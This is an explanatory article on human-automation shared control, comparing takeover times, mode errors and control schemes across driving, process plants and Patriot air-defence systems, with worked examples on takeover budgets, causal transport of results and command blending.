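# Human-AI collaboration in control systems: which findings from driving hold in industry and the military

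## What it means for a person and an AI system to share control

In human-AI collaboration in control systems, people and automation jointly run a machine or an industrial process. A driver and a lane-keeping system steer the same car. Operators in a control room watch software hold the temperatures and flows in a chemical plant. An air-defence crew sits at a console while a computer classifies incoming objects and, in some modes, fires at them. Psychologists and engineers have studied such arrangements since the 1950s, in a field called human factors. A large share of recent experiments involves driving, partly because driving simulator studies can use anyone who can drive, rather than reactor operators or missile crews. Designers of plants and weapons would like to use these findings, but only some of the results hold outside the car. It is easy to misjudge which ones do, because the same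 terms describe quite different arrangements.

All of these systems contain a control loop. When someone adjusts a shower, the skin senses the temperature, the person decides whether it is right, the hand turns the tap, and the change in the water is the feedback that starts the next round. Because the pipe delays that feedback, a guest who doesn't know the shower turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, is scalded and then turns it back too far. The owner knows where to set the tap and hardly waits for the feedback. Engineers call this open-loop control. With a thermostatic valve, the loop runs by itself and the person only chooses the temperature. Automation can take over the sensing, the deciding, the acting or any mixture of them, so the first question about any human-machine arrangement is which parts the person keeps, and when.

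### Forms of control

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) draws the basic distinction between shared and traded control. It reviews how people control remote underwater vehicles, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. In shared control, the person and the computer act on the same task at the same time, while in traded control they take turns. For example, two people share control of a shower tap when they both have their hands on it, and trade control when one lets go so that the other can try.

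Supervisory control is an older idea of Sheridan's, from a 1967 article with Ferrell about a remote robot. The automation runs the process, while a person sets its goals, monitors it and occasionally intervenes. For example, an operator who wants an undersea arm to remove a nut enters a short program that tells the arm to grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull, and to repeat this until the nut comes free. She watches the arm work and can take over with the control stick whenever something looks wrong. Taking over is a trade of control, so supervisory control usually includes traded control.

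Decision support, such as a lane-departure warning or a suggested diagnosis on a plant operator's screen, leaves the action to the person. With envelope protection, the person acts and the automation intervenes only when the machine is about to leave its safe limits, as when a car brakes by itself just before a collision.

By the 2010s "shared control" had become a loose label for much of this. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) reports that a search for the phrase in one engineering database found 348 publications from 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 from 2000 to 2016. Many studies used the phrase without defining it. Abbink and colleagues proposed a stricter definition than Sheridan and Verplank's. The person and the robot must interact "congruently", meaning at the same time, through a whole cycle of perceiving and acting. The task must be dynamic, and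 either party must be able to do it alone under ideal conditions.

Abbink and colleagues thereby rule out traded control, where the two parties act at different times, as well as warnings and decision support, which help the person perceive but leave the acting to them. Their last condition excludes the computers that stabilise a high-performance aircraft, because no pilot could react fast enough to do that job alone if the computer failed. They allow control to be shared at levels above steering. For instance, a person and an intelligent wheelchair may both contribute to the decision to turn at the next suitable place.

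Similar hardware can support either traded or shared control. Adaptive cruise control is traded control because it adjusts the car's speed to the gap ahead while the driver's foot rests, and the driver takes over when it reaches a limit. A haptic gas pedal can use the same sensors, but control is shared because the pedal turns the gap into a force under the driver's foot, which the driver can push through. Surgical robots divide in much the same way. The ROBODOC system mills the bone for a joint implant by itself while the surgeon monitors it and can abort. With the RIO arm, the surgeon moves the cutting tool and feels resistance only when the tool begins to leave the planned region. Abbink and colleagues count the RIO arm as haptic shared control, meaning shared control through forces that the person feels, though a force that appears only at a boundary is also quite close to envelope protection.

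The same machine can also switch between forms of control. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with air-defence systems, describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In the F-18 case, an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. That order suited the semi-automatic mode, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so a launcher that became ready would fire. One fired at a false radar track, and the missile's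 seeker then found the F-18.

### How the ideas reached driving

Driving researchers inherited most of these ideas from military and industrial research. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on supervisory control at MIT, according to a Naval Ocean Systems Center report on an undersea manipulator, so the vocabulary had military backing early on. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known account of what goes wrong with automation, deals mainly with industrial process plants and includes some examples from the cockpit.

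She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operators also get two new duties, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over control requires skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing around the target. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may have lost some of this skill, yet takeover usually happens when the process is misbehaving and requires more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this. An operator who must act at once on an automated plant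 has no time to do so.

Monitoring is no easier. Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens there. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. A worse problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant uses a computer precisely to decide faster than a person and take more variables into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until correction no longer works.

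Bainbridge concluded that the operator's contribution can become more crucial as automation gets more advanced. The most successful systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

In her five-page paper, Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and gives no estimate of how much worse a monitoring operator performs than one who has been in control throughout. Some of the results she cites are mixed. In one set, people did better by hand when controlling a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. She also writes that when a failure runs its course within a few seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, even an operator with a current picture of the plant's state cannot help. Such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, she argues, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences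 of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

Ideas about monitoring from plants and cockpits also fit missile batteries. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, described the monitoring problem for missile crews as a Catch-22, in which the Army brings in automation because it should outperform people, then relies on people to notice when it is wrong. Hawley had drawn on the same research in an unpublished 1992 paper, when he was urging caution about Patriot's automatic mode. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the investigating team told him that the old paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This is Hawley's own account, and a general warning is more likely to prove right than a specific one. Hawley has since applied these ideas to self-driving cars,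 where he expects that drivers will be unable to stop what they are doing and take control quickly and smoothly.

### Three settings compared

How much trouble Bainbridge's ironies cause depends on the setting. The table below compares three settings: a car with driving automation, a plant control room, and a military system, which may be a crewed air-defence battery or a station from which a crew controls drones. These settings differ in nearly every respect that matters to the person. The time budget in the first row is the time from a takeover request or a failure until it is too late to act.

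| | Car with driving automation | Plant control room | Air-defence battery or drone station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Usually seconds | Seconds for the fastest failures, several minutes or more for slower ones | Very short against ballistic missiles, often longer for drone tasks |
| Operator training | A driving licence, often with no instruction in the automation | Training for the particular plant, ideally with simulator practice | Military courses and crew drills |
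| Crew size | One driver | Usually a shift team, which varies with the plant | A crew, with higher headquarters above it |
| Processes supervised | One vehicle | One plant with many control loops | Many tracked objects at once, or one or more drones |
| Adversary | Normally none | Normally none, apart from sabotage | An enemy who may deceive, jam or swamp the system |
| Cost of a wrong action | Injury or death in and around the car | Anything from spoiled product to a major accident | Loss of friendly or civilian aircraft, or an attack that gets through |

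Time does not neatly separate the settings, because the plant and military columns both range from seconds to much longer. At the short end, people may have no useful part in individual decisions. Hawley considers a ballistic-missile engagement too complex and too brief for direct human participation, and he warns that in a mass attack a crew that distrusts the automation and keeps interfering could lose the fight. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes a minimum decision time for operators of AI weapons, on the ground that someone with less than a few seconds can end up approving decisions without assessing them. But the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, where operators have the least time.

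Professional operators are not always adequately trained. Hawley and colleagues report that the Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns considered Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". A soldier who has practised a fixed drill many times may be as unprepared as a driver for events outside that drill.

An adversary affects how likely the automation is to fail, as well as how much is at stake when it does. Bad weather and sharp bends occur on the road regardless of the automation's weaknesses, but an enemy who learns of a weakness can deliberately create the conditions that trigger it, as often as possible. Failure rates from peacetime trials may therefore be of little use for predicting failures in combat.

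In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to the US Central Command release *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports a general view that a Kuwaiti Patriot missile was to blame, but also cites a Wall Street Journal story in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The incident is weak evidence about automation because sources disagree about which weapon was responsible.

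Control systems also differ in whether the operator can simply stop, which the table leaves out. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. A car can often brake to a halt and many plants can shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and stopping a missile battery exposes whatever it protects. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. He adds that, by luck, no more ballistic missiles came after the order.

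### What can transfer

A claim that a driving result "transfers" to an industrial plant or a military battery can mean three things. It can mean that the same cause produces the same kind of trouble in both settings. It can mean that the effect is similar in size, so that a delay measured in a car predicts the delay in a control room. Or it can mean only that a design practice that helps in one setting also helps in the other.

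Plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get the feel of the plant, because a person who has not been controlling a process lacks a current picture of it and needs time to build one. The same should hold for a driver who looks up from a phone, but the length of time does not transfer. The operators had to take in a great many interacting variables, while a driver has to take in a stretch of road and a few other vehicles, and has seconds to do it. The operators' 15 to 30 minutes was also a habit, not a measured minimum, so it should not be used in a formula. Drivers cannot use the operators' remedy either, because they cannot start preparing 15 minutes before an emergency.

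Designers need numbers, but a takeover time measured in a simulator is specific to the road, warning and group of drivers tested, even when the reason for the delay is the same everywhere.

Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from a system built for a different setting, without enough thought about the differences. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its firing logic came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a largely automatic response made sense and tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, with far more chances to misidentify radar contacts. Early studies, including Hawley's, supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. After Patriot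 engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army became less cautious and came to rely on the mode. Its suitability against ballistic missiles did not make it suitable for airspace that also contained friendly aircraft.

### Controllers that learn from data

Most of the automation in this history follows rules that engineers wrote. Such systems can fail badly. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. But a person who knows the rules can say roughly where failures are likely, and operators can learn this. Drivers with adaptive cruise control, for example, can learn that it may lose the car ahead in a sharp bend or on a roundabout, and that it tracks less well in bad weather.

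A learned controller gets its behaviour from examples. The engineers of a neural network that recognises pedestrians choose its structure and training data, but they never write down the conditions under which it will label a shape a pedestrian. It may fail on a scene that looks ordinary to the driver and cope with one that the driver finds hard. A person working with a human colleague or simple automation can pay closer attention when the task gets difficult, but their sense of difficulty is a poor guide to when a learned system needs watching. A vehicle may combine learned perception with hand-written rules for braking, but those rules are of little help if the perception has missed the pedestrian.

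ARI names brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to adversaries as operational risks of military AI, and it classes them as design problems rather than operator problems. It wants suppliers to document training data and known failure modes before they win a contract. That seems sensible, but the unknown failure modes are the ones that would surprise a crew. Bainbridge had gone further, writing that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Large neural networks generally don't meet that condition. They also conflict with her demand that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a network that misreads a scene can produce an output that looks just like a correct one.

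Updates can also make shared control harder. Hawley argues that crews have to build trust gradually, from experience of when a system is right, and that this trust is always specific to the situation. When a manufacturer retrains a controller and installs the new version, part of that experience no longer applies, and the operator may be unable to tell which part. Rule-based systems change too. The Army upgraded Patriot several times from 1988 onwards, and tests of its software upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003. But an engineer who edits a rule can tell the crew what changed, whereas retraining can shift a great many parameters at once. A version that performs better on average may do worse on a bend that a particular driver takes every day. Updates could do harm in this way, but this reasoning does not show how much.

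Learned controllers also complicate the experiments. Abbink and colleagues admitted that researchers, themselves included, had often tested shared control only on the tasks they had designed it for, which left its limits undiscovered, and they called for trials beyond those limits. An experimenter can look up a limit of rule-based cruise control and stage a sharp bend to test it, but a learned controller's limit has to be found first, and perhaps found again after the next update. A simulator study with a scripted failure can measure how people respond once the automation has gone wrong, but it reveals much less about whether they would have anticipated the failure after months with a real system that kept changing.

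## Handing control back to a person, and how much time it takes

A woman is reading on a tablet while her car drives itself along a motorway at 130 km/h. The car detects an obstacle it cannot handle and sounds a takeover request, a signal that she must resume control. She has to notice the tone and realise it concerns her. Then she looks up, works out what is wrong and where the other cars are, decides whether to brake or change lanes, and moves her hands and feet. The car then needs time to slow down or move sideways.

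The takeover succeeds if all of this fits into the time budget $T$:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{look}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{machine}} < T$$

This inequality is a simplification. Some stages can overlap, as when a driver reaches for the wheel while still looking around, and the sum then overestimates the time needed. If the driver misreads the scene and has to start again, the sum is too low. But the inequality makes it easy to see which stage takes the most time, and this differs a great deal between a car and a plant.

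### A car and a storage tank

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres per second, so a time budget of 7 seconds puts the obstacle about 250 metres ahead. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 m/s², the car needs about 82 metres to stop. That leaves the driver roughly 170 metres, or 4.7 seconds at full speed, before she must brake. The stop itself lasts 4.5 seconds, but at full speed the car would cover the same distance in 2.3 seconds, so it takes only that much of the budget. If she brakes after 3 seconds, she stops about 60 metres short of the obstacle, but if she brakes after 5 seconds, she hits it at about 44 km/h.

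In an example with invented figures, the pump that empties a storage tank in a chemical plant fails. An alarm sounds when the tank is 80 per cent full, and the level rises by one percentage point a minute, so the operator has 20 minutes before the tank overflows. She needs a minute to notice the alarm, another to find the right display, 4 minutes to understand the fault and one to decide what to do. A colleague needs 6 minutes to walk to a valve and close it, and the flow takes another minute to stop. The total is 14 minutes. If she needs 12 minutes to understand the fault instead of 4, the total is 22 minutes and the tank overflows.

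A warning tone that saves one second gives the driver another 36 metres to respond, but makes no difference to the plant operator's tank. A faster diagnosis would help the operator far more.

Remote control adds further delay. When a crew flies a drone over a satellite link, both the picture they see and the commands they send arrive late. For some tasks, the total time needed to hand over control and respond cannot be made short enough. Hawley considers a ballistic-missile engagement too brief for direct human participation, which implies that the time available, $T$, is shorter than the human stages alone.

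### What the driving experiments measured

The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request. Engineers designing a Level 3 car need to know how early that request must come.

In 2013, Gold, Damböck and colleagues published *Take over!*, an early test of how much time drivers need to take back control. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator, told them that the automation was flawless, and gave them a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes on a three-lane motorway, the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal a crash in their lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before reaching the crash, and half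 had 7. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without any warning.

Drivers with the 5-second budget braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds, they braked after 3.10 seconds and steered after 3.65. They used more than half of the two extra seconds before acting, which left less than one extra second for the manoeuvre.

Drivers taking over from automation still drove more roughly than people who had been driving all along. Gold and colleagues judged quality by the highest combined acceleration from braking and swerving after the request. With the 7-second budget, it averaged 5.67 metres per second squared after automated driving and 1.78 after manual driving; with 5 seconds, it averaged 6.81 and 2.89. The drivers who took over with 7 seconds had more time left for the manoeuvre than the manual drivers with 5 seconds, but manoeuvred more violently.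 Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had kept the middle lane empty, so nobody hit a car in the blind spot.

The groups were small, with 28 drivers using automation and 13 driving manually after exclusions, so the exact ratios mean little. But the difference between the groups was statistically significant at both time budgets, and it suggests that a driver can act in time without having understood the scene.

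*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The highest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

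Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how each factor affects takeover time. The baseline is a driver using Level 3 automation or above who hears a takeover request in an urgent situation. She is doing a visual task with nothing in her hands and has no other traffic to consider. The table shows how changing one condition affects the predicted time.

| Change from the baseline | Predicted average takeover time |
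|---|---|
| No change | 2.15 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Driver holds a device | 2.71 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver must take other traffic into account | 2.58 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 1.62 s |

Urgency has the largest effect on how long drivers take to resume control, and drivers who have more time take longer. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver who is in no hurry checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat first. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer. The 2.72-second average therefore depends heavily on how much time experimenters gave drivers. Likewise,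 a control-room operator may take ten minutes over a slow fault only because that much time is available.

Drivers also get faster with practice, by about a second between the first takeover and the second in experiments that compared the two. Most of the 129 experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so the average times are probably shorter than a driver would need if the first real takeover request came after months of uneventful trips. Age had no clear effect, even in comparisons of people around 20 with people around 70. Older drivers have slower reflexes, but they may also be more cautious and start earlier.

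Engineers cannot use any of these averages as a safe time budget, because crashes come from the slowest drivers. In Gold's simulator, the 7-second group's braking times averaged 3.10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.66. The 4.7-second deadline calculated above is about two and a half standard deviations longer than that average. If braking times followed a bell curve, roughly one driver in 150 would miss it. Real response times have a longer tail on the slow side, so the share is probably higher, but thirteen people are too few to show how much higher. The pooled averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

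In earlier reviews, Radlmayr and Bengler judged that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues, with far more data, declined to recommend any general time budget. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed took place in simulators, often with a narrow range of staged failures such as a crashed car in the lane, and measured how soon drivers acted but not how well. Zhang and colleagues expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads better than the number of seconds. They advised preparing and training drivers, keeping handheld devices out of cars that might issue urgent takeover requests, and building sensors with a longer range. Another remedy is to let the driver and the automation steer together for a few seconds, with forces that the driver can feel in the wheel.

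### Level 3 cars in 2026

Several carmakers are moving away from systems that hand control back and forth between car and driver. S&P Global reported in *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (April 2026) that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series. It expected Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. All three were putting more effort into advanced Level 2 systems, which may let drivers take their hands off the wheel but require them to keep watching the road.

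Much of the retreat can be explained by money. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, and until recently they worked only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 system is driving. The retreat is therefore only weak evidence that takeovers are unsafe, although TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) reports that some executives and experts consider switching control between car and driver unworkable or dangerous.

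Other companies are continuing to work on Level 3 systems. Ford plans to offer one in affordable electric cars from 2028, General Motors and Honda have announced plans of their own, and Mercedes intends to return with an improved version in a few years. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen's Chinese group has begun tests in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027.

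The low speed limits that put buyers off made takeovers easier, because a driver has less time to take over at higher speeds unless the sensors also improve. A sensor with a range of 250 metres gives the driver 15 seconds at 60 km/h but only 7 at 130 km/h. The first version of UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, allowed up to 60 km/h in a single lane, which suits traffic jams, according to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. The later version allows 130 km/h and lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, it has been in force since January 2023. But each country must also write it into national law, and by April 2026 few besides Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic had done so.

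Regulation 157 requires the car to stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car must also turn off whatever she is watching on its screens as soon as it issues the request. This helps her notice the request and look up, but the requirement does not cover a phone in her hand.

China has published a mandatory standard for autonomous vehicles that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires the automated system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* in The Standard. Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over, as the journalist 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. A camera can detect that a driver has fallen asleep, but it will have more trouble telling whether a driver with open eyes has understood what is happening ahead, which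 was the weak point in Gold's experiment.

Broader UN rules for self-driving vehicles should follow in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Member countries that object or decide not to apply them are exempt, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

If a car can stop automatically, it need not crash when the driver fails to take over within the time budget, though stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous. Aircraft and missile batteries cannot simply stop, so their crews still depend on someone taking over in time.

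### Mode errors

The takeovers described so far all began with a signal. In a mode error, a person acts as if the system were in a different mode from the one it is in, and there may be no signal. The Patriot officer made this error in 2003 when he ordered his launchers to ready while his batteries were in automatic mode.

Drivers can make the same mistake in a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3. The car steers itself in both modes, and they may feel identical to the driver, but in Level 2 she has to watch the road. If she thinks she is in Level 3, she may look away, leaving nobody to catch what the car misses. Drivers could also switch the automation off by accident. In Gold's simulator, it shut down as soon as the driver steered or braked. This is convenient in an emergency, but a driver who knocks the wheel while reaching for her bag could take control of the car without knowing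 it.

In the inequality, $t_{\text{notice}}$ then has no upper limit, because the person is not waiting for anything. A longer time budget or a louder takeover request won't fix that. The remedy is to have few modes and make each one unmistakable. The new Chinese standard partly does this by specifying how cars must signal that the automation is ready, active or off, and by requiring manufacturers to explain to users how their role changes.

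Mode errors are likely to occur across domains, because they require only a machine with several modes and a person who cannot easily tell them apart. How often they occur depends on the number of modes, the displays and how often the system changes mode by itself, so an error rate from cars would not predict the rate in a missile battery.

### Plenty of time and a hard diagnosis

A driver who looks up after a takeover request can often see the reason for it through the windscreen, whereas a plant operator usually has to infer the fault from the instruments because it is inside a pipe or a vessel.

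One fault can also set off dozens of alarms, which engineers call an alarm flood. If a cooling pump stops, for example, the flow drops, the temperature downstream rises, and then the pressure rises too. A relief valve opens, the level in another vessel falls, and a second pump shuts down automatically to prevent damage. Each of these events has its own alarm, and every alarm is correct.

The operator has to reason backwards from many symptoms to one cause. The order of the alarms doesn't reliably show the cause, because a sensitive instrument that measures a consequence may respond before a slow one near the cause. Meanwhile, the plant keeps changing, and new alarms push the old ones down the screen. Even if she has 20 minutes, compared with a driver's 7 seconds, she may fail because she spends the time on the wrong explanation.

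Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a takeover request given by sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, in the few experiments that compared them directly. This finding is of limited use in a plant during an alarm flood, because the operator already knows that something is wrong and another sound is one more thing to silence. She would gain more from software that groups the alarms under a probable cause and holds back those that merely follow from it. However, such software may hide a second, independent fault by grouping it under the first.

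The operator may also have less time to take over than it seems. If an automatic controller compensates for a leak for an hour before reaching its limit, as Bainbridge feared, the operator learns of the leak an hour late.

Airline pilots can face either kind of takeover. At cruising altitude they often have minutes to respond, but may struggle to work out which of several conflicting instruments to believe. Shortly before landing they have seconds, as drivers do. An average response time for cockpits or control rooms would therefore be even harder to use than the 2.72-second average from driving, unless it was reported with the type of fault, the alarms and the time available.

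### Carrying a result from one setting to another

Suppose that researchers have tested a new takeover alert on drivers, and a plant wants to know how much it would help in the control room. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a prediction is legitimate. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and measure its effect in each age group. They want to predict the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers only need to reweight the results:

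$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ is the outcome and $z$ is age, the characteristic that differs between the two populations. $P$ stands for a probability in Los Angeles, where the trial took place, and $P^*$ for one in New York. The bar means "given". The expression $do(x)$ means that the experimenters assigned the treatment, rather than observing people who chose it. So $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ is the probability of the outcome among treated people of age $z$ in Los Angeles, and $P^*(z)$ is the share of New Yorkers who are that age. The sign $\sum_z$ adds up the product of the two over all age groups.

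For the takeover alert, let $y$ be a successful takeover and $z$ the time budget (short, medium or long). The numbers here are invented. In the driving experiments, the alert raises the share of successful takeovers by 20 percentage points when the budget is short, by 8 when it is medium and by 1 when it is long. The formula gives the success rate with the alert, and the same weights apply without it, so we can use them to average the three gains directly.

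| Time budget | Gain from the alert | Share of takeovers in driving | Share of takeovers in the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 points | 50% | 5% |
| Medium | 8 points | 40% | 15% |
| Long | 1 point | 10% | 80% |
| **Average gain** | | **13.3 points** | **3.0 points** |

For driving, the sum is 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 13.3. For the control room, it is 0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.0. For any given time budget, the alert helps equally in both settings, but its overall benefit is much smaller in the control room because short budgets are rare there. Applying the driving result directly to the control room would overstate the benefit by a factor of more than four.

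The calculation holds only if time is the only difference that matters, but control-room operators also have professional training. If the driving experiments tested only ordinary drivers, the alert's effect on trained people is unknown at every time budget, and reweighting the results cannot supply it. The alert might help them less, because they would have caught the problem anyway, or more, because they know what to do once alerted.

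Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They make such assumptions visible by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every variable whose workings may differ between the two populations. The formula above is valid for a diagram in which only $z$ is marked. If training changes how people respond to the alert, the outcome needs a mark too, and the driving results are no longer enough to answer the question. Deciding where the marks belong takes knowledge of drivers and operators. People can disagree about it, but the diagram lets them see where they disagree.

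Their other examples show two more weaknesses in the takeover calculation. In one, researchers group people by language skill, which is only a stand-in for age. People with the same skill may then differ in age between the two cities and respond differently to the treatment. The time budget could be a similar stand-in. A long budget usually means an easy takeover in driving, but in a plant it may come with an alarm flood and a hard diagnosis. The 1-point gain for drivers with long budgets may therefore be wrong for operators with long budgets.

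In the other example, the treatment itself changes a characteristic, the time budget. If the new alert also sounds earlier than the old one, some takeovers move from the short group to the medium group, and the old shares no longer apply. The plant would have to estimate how often each time budget occurs with the new alert installed.

"Long" can also mean very different amounts of time. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier review of 25 driving experiments with time budgets of 0 to 30 seconds. A plant operator's 20 minutes is far outside that range, so no driving data would support the most heavily weighted figure in the control-room column. To measure that figure, researchers would have to test the alert on trained operators in a plant simulator, with slow faults and realistic alarm floods.

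## Steering together, and systems that step in at the last moment

Some systems keep the driver steering throughout, so she doesn't have to take back control from the automation. With haptic guidance, a motor adds force to the wheel while she steers. With command blending, a computer combines her command and the automation's into one. Envelope protection, such as automatic emergency braking, intervenes only when a crash is almost certain.

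### A force in the steering wheel

In its simplest form, haptic guidance applies a torque to the wheel in proportion to the car's distance from the path that the automation has planned:

$$\tau = -K e$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $e$ is the car's distance from the path and $K$ is the strength of the guidance. The minus sign means the torque steers the car back towards the path. Suppose $K$ is 2 newton-metres per metre (an invented figure) and the driver wants to give a cyclist half a metre more room than the planned path allows. She feels a torque of 1 newton-metre, about what a half-litre bottle of water would exert hung from the side of the wheel, and can resist it for as long as she likes. If engineers raise $K$ to 10, the torque rises to 5 newton-metres, equivalent to five bottles, and she has to work hard to leave the path.

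*A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) calls such a system coupled because a mechanical link joins the driver's hands, the motor and the front wheels. The driver has the final authority as long as she applies enough force. But the force she needs grows as the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, so the automation gains authority.

Guidance can also be passive. A flight instructor whose controls are linked to the student's can push the stick the right way, or just hold it more firmly when the student is about to make a mistake. Likewise, a motor can stiffen the steering wheel without turning it. Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues (2017), in *Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles*, describe H-mode, an interface for cars and aircraft that imitates riding a horse. On a "tight rein" the person steers and the automation adds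 small forces. On a "loose rein" the automation leads, and the person uses the stick or wheel to start manoeuvres.

### Averaging two commands

Command blending computes a weighted average:

$$u = (1-a)\,u_{\text{human}} + a\,u_{\text{automation}}$$

Here $u$ is the command that reaches the machine, such as a steering angle, and $a$ is the automation's share of the authority, between 0 and 1. With $a$ at 0.25, if the driver steers 4 degrees left and the automation steers 2 degrees left, the car steers 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 degrees left. Arbitration is the rule that sets $a$.

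Marcano and colleagues point out that this formula does not literally describe an ordinary steering wheel. With an ordinary wheel, the driver's torque and the automation's add up on one shaft, and no computer can scale down the driver's. Blending them requires steer-by-wire, in which the steering wheel only sends an electrical signal and a motor turns the front wheels. Steer-by-wire can also give the automation final authority, however hard the driver pulls.

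Averaging works well when the two commands differ only in size, but it can fail when they go in opposite directions. Suppose a crate lies in the road and the car must steer at least 6 degrees to either side to miss it. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the automation 10 degrees right. Either command would be safe on its own, but with $a$ at 0.5 the average is zero, and the car hits the crate.

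A different weight doesn't necessarily help. Counting left as negative, the blended command is

$$u = -10(1-a) + 10a = 20a - 10$$

The car hits the crate whenever this value lies between −6 and 6, which happens for every $a$ between 0.2 and 0.8, so it misses only if one party has at least four fifths of the authority. With haptic guidance, the driver would feel the automation pushing against her through the wheel, which is unpleasant but tells her that they disagree. In a steer-by-wire car without force feedback, she would turn the wheel to the left and see the car go straight.

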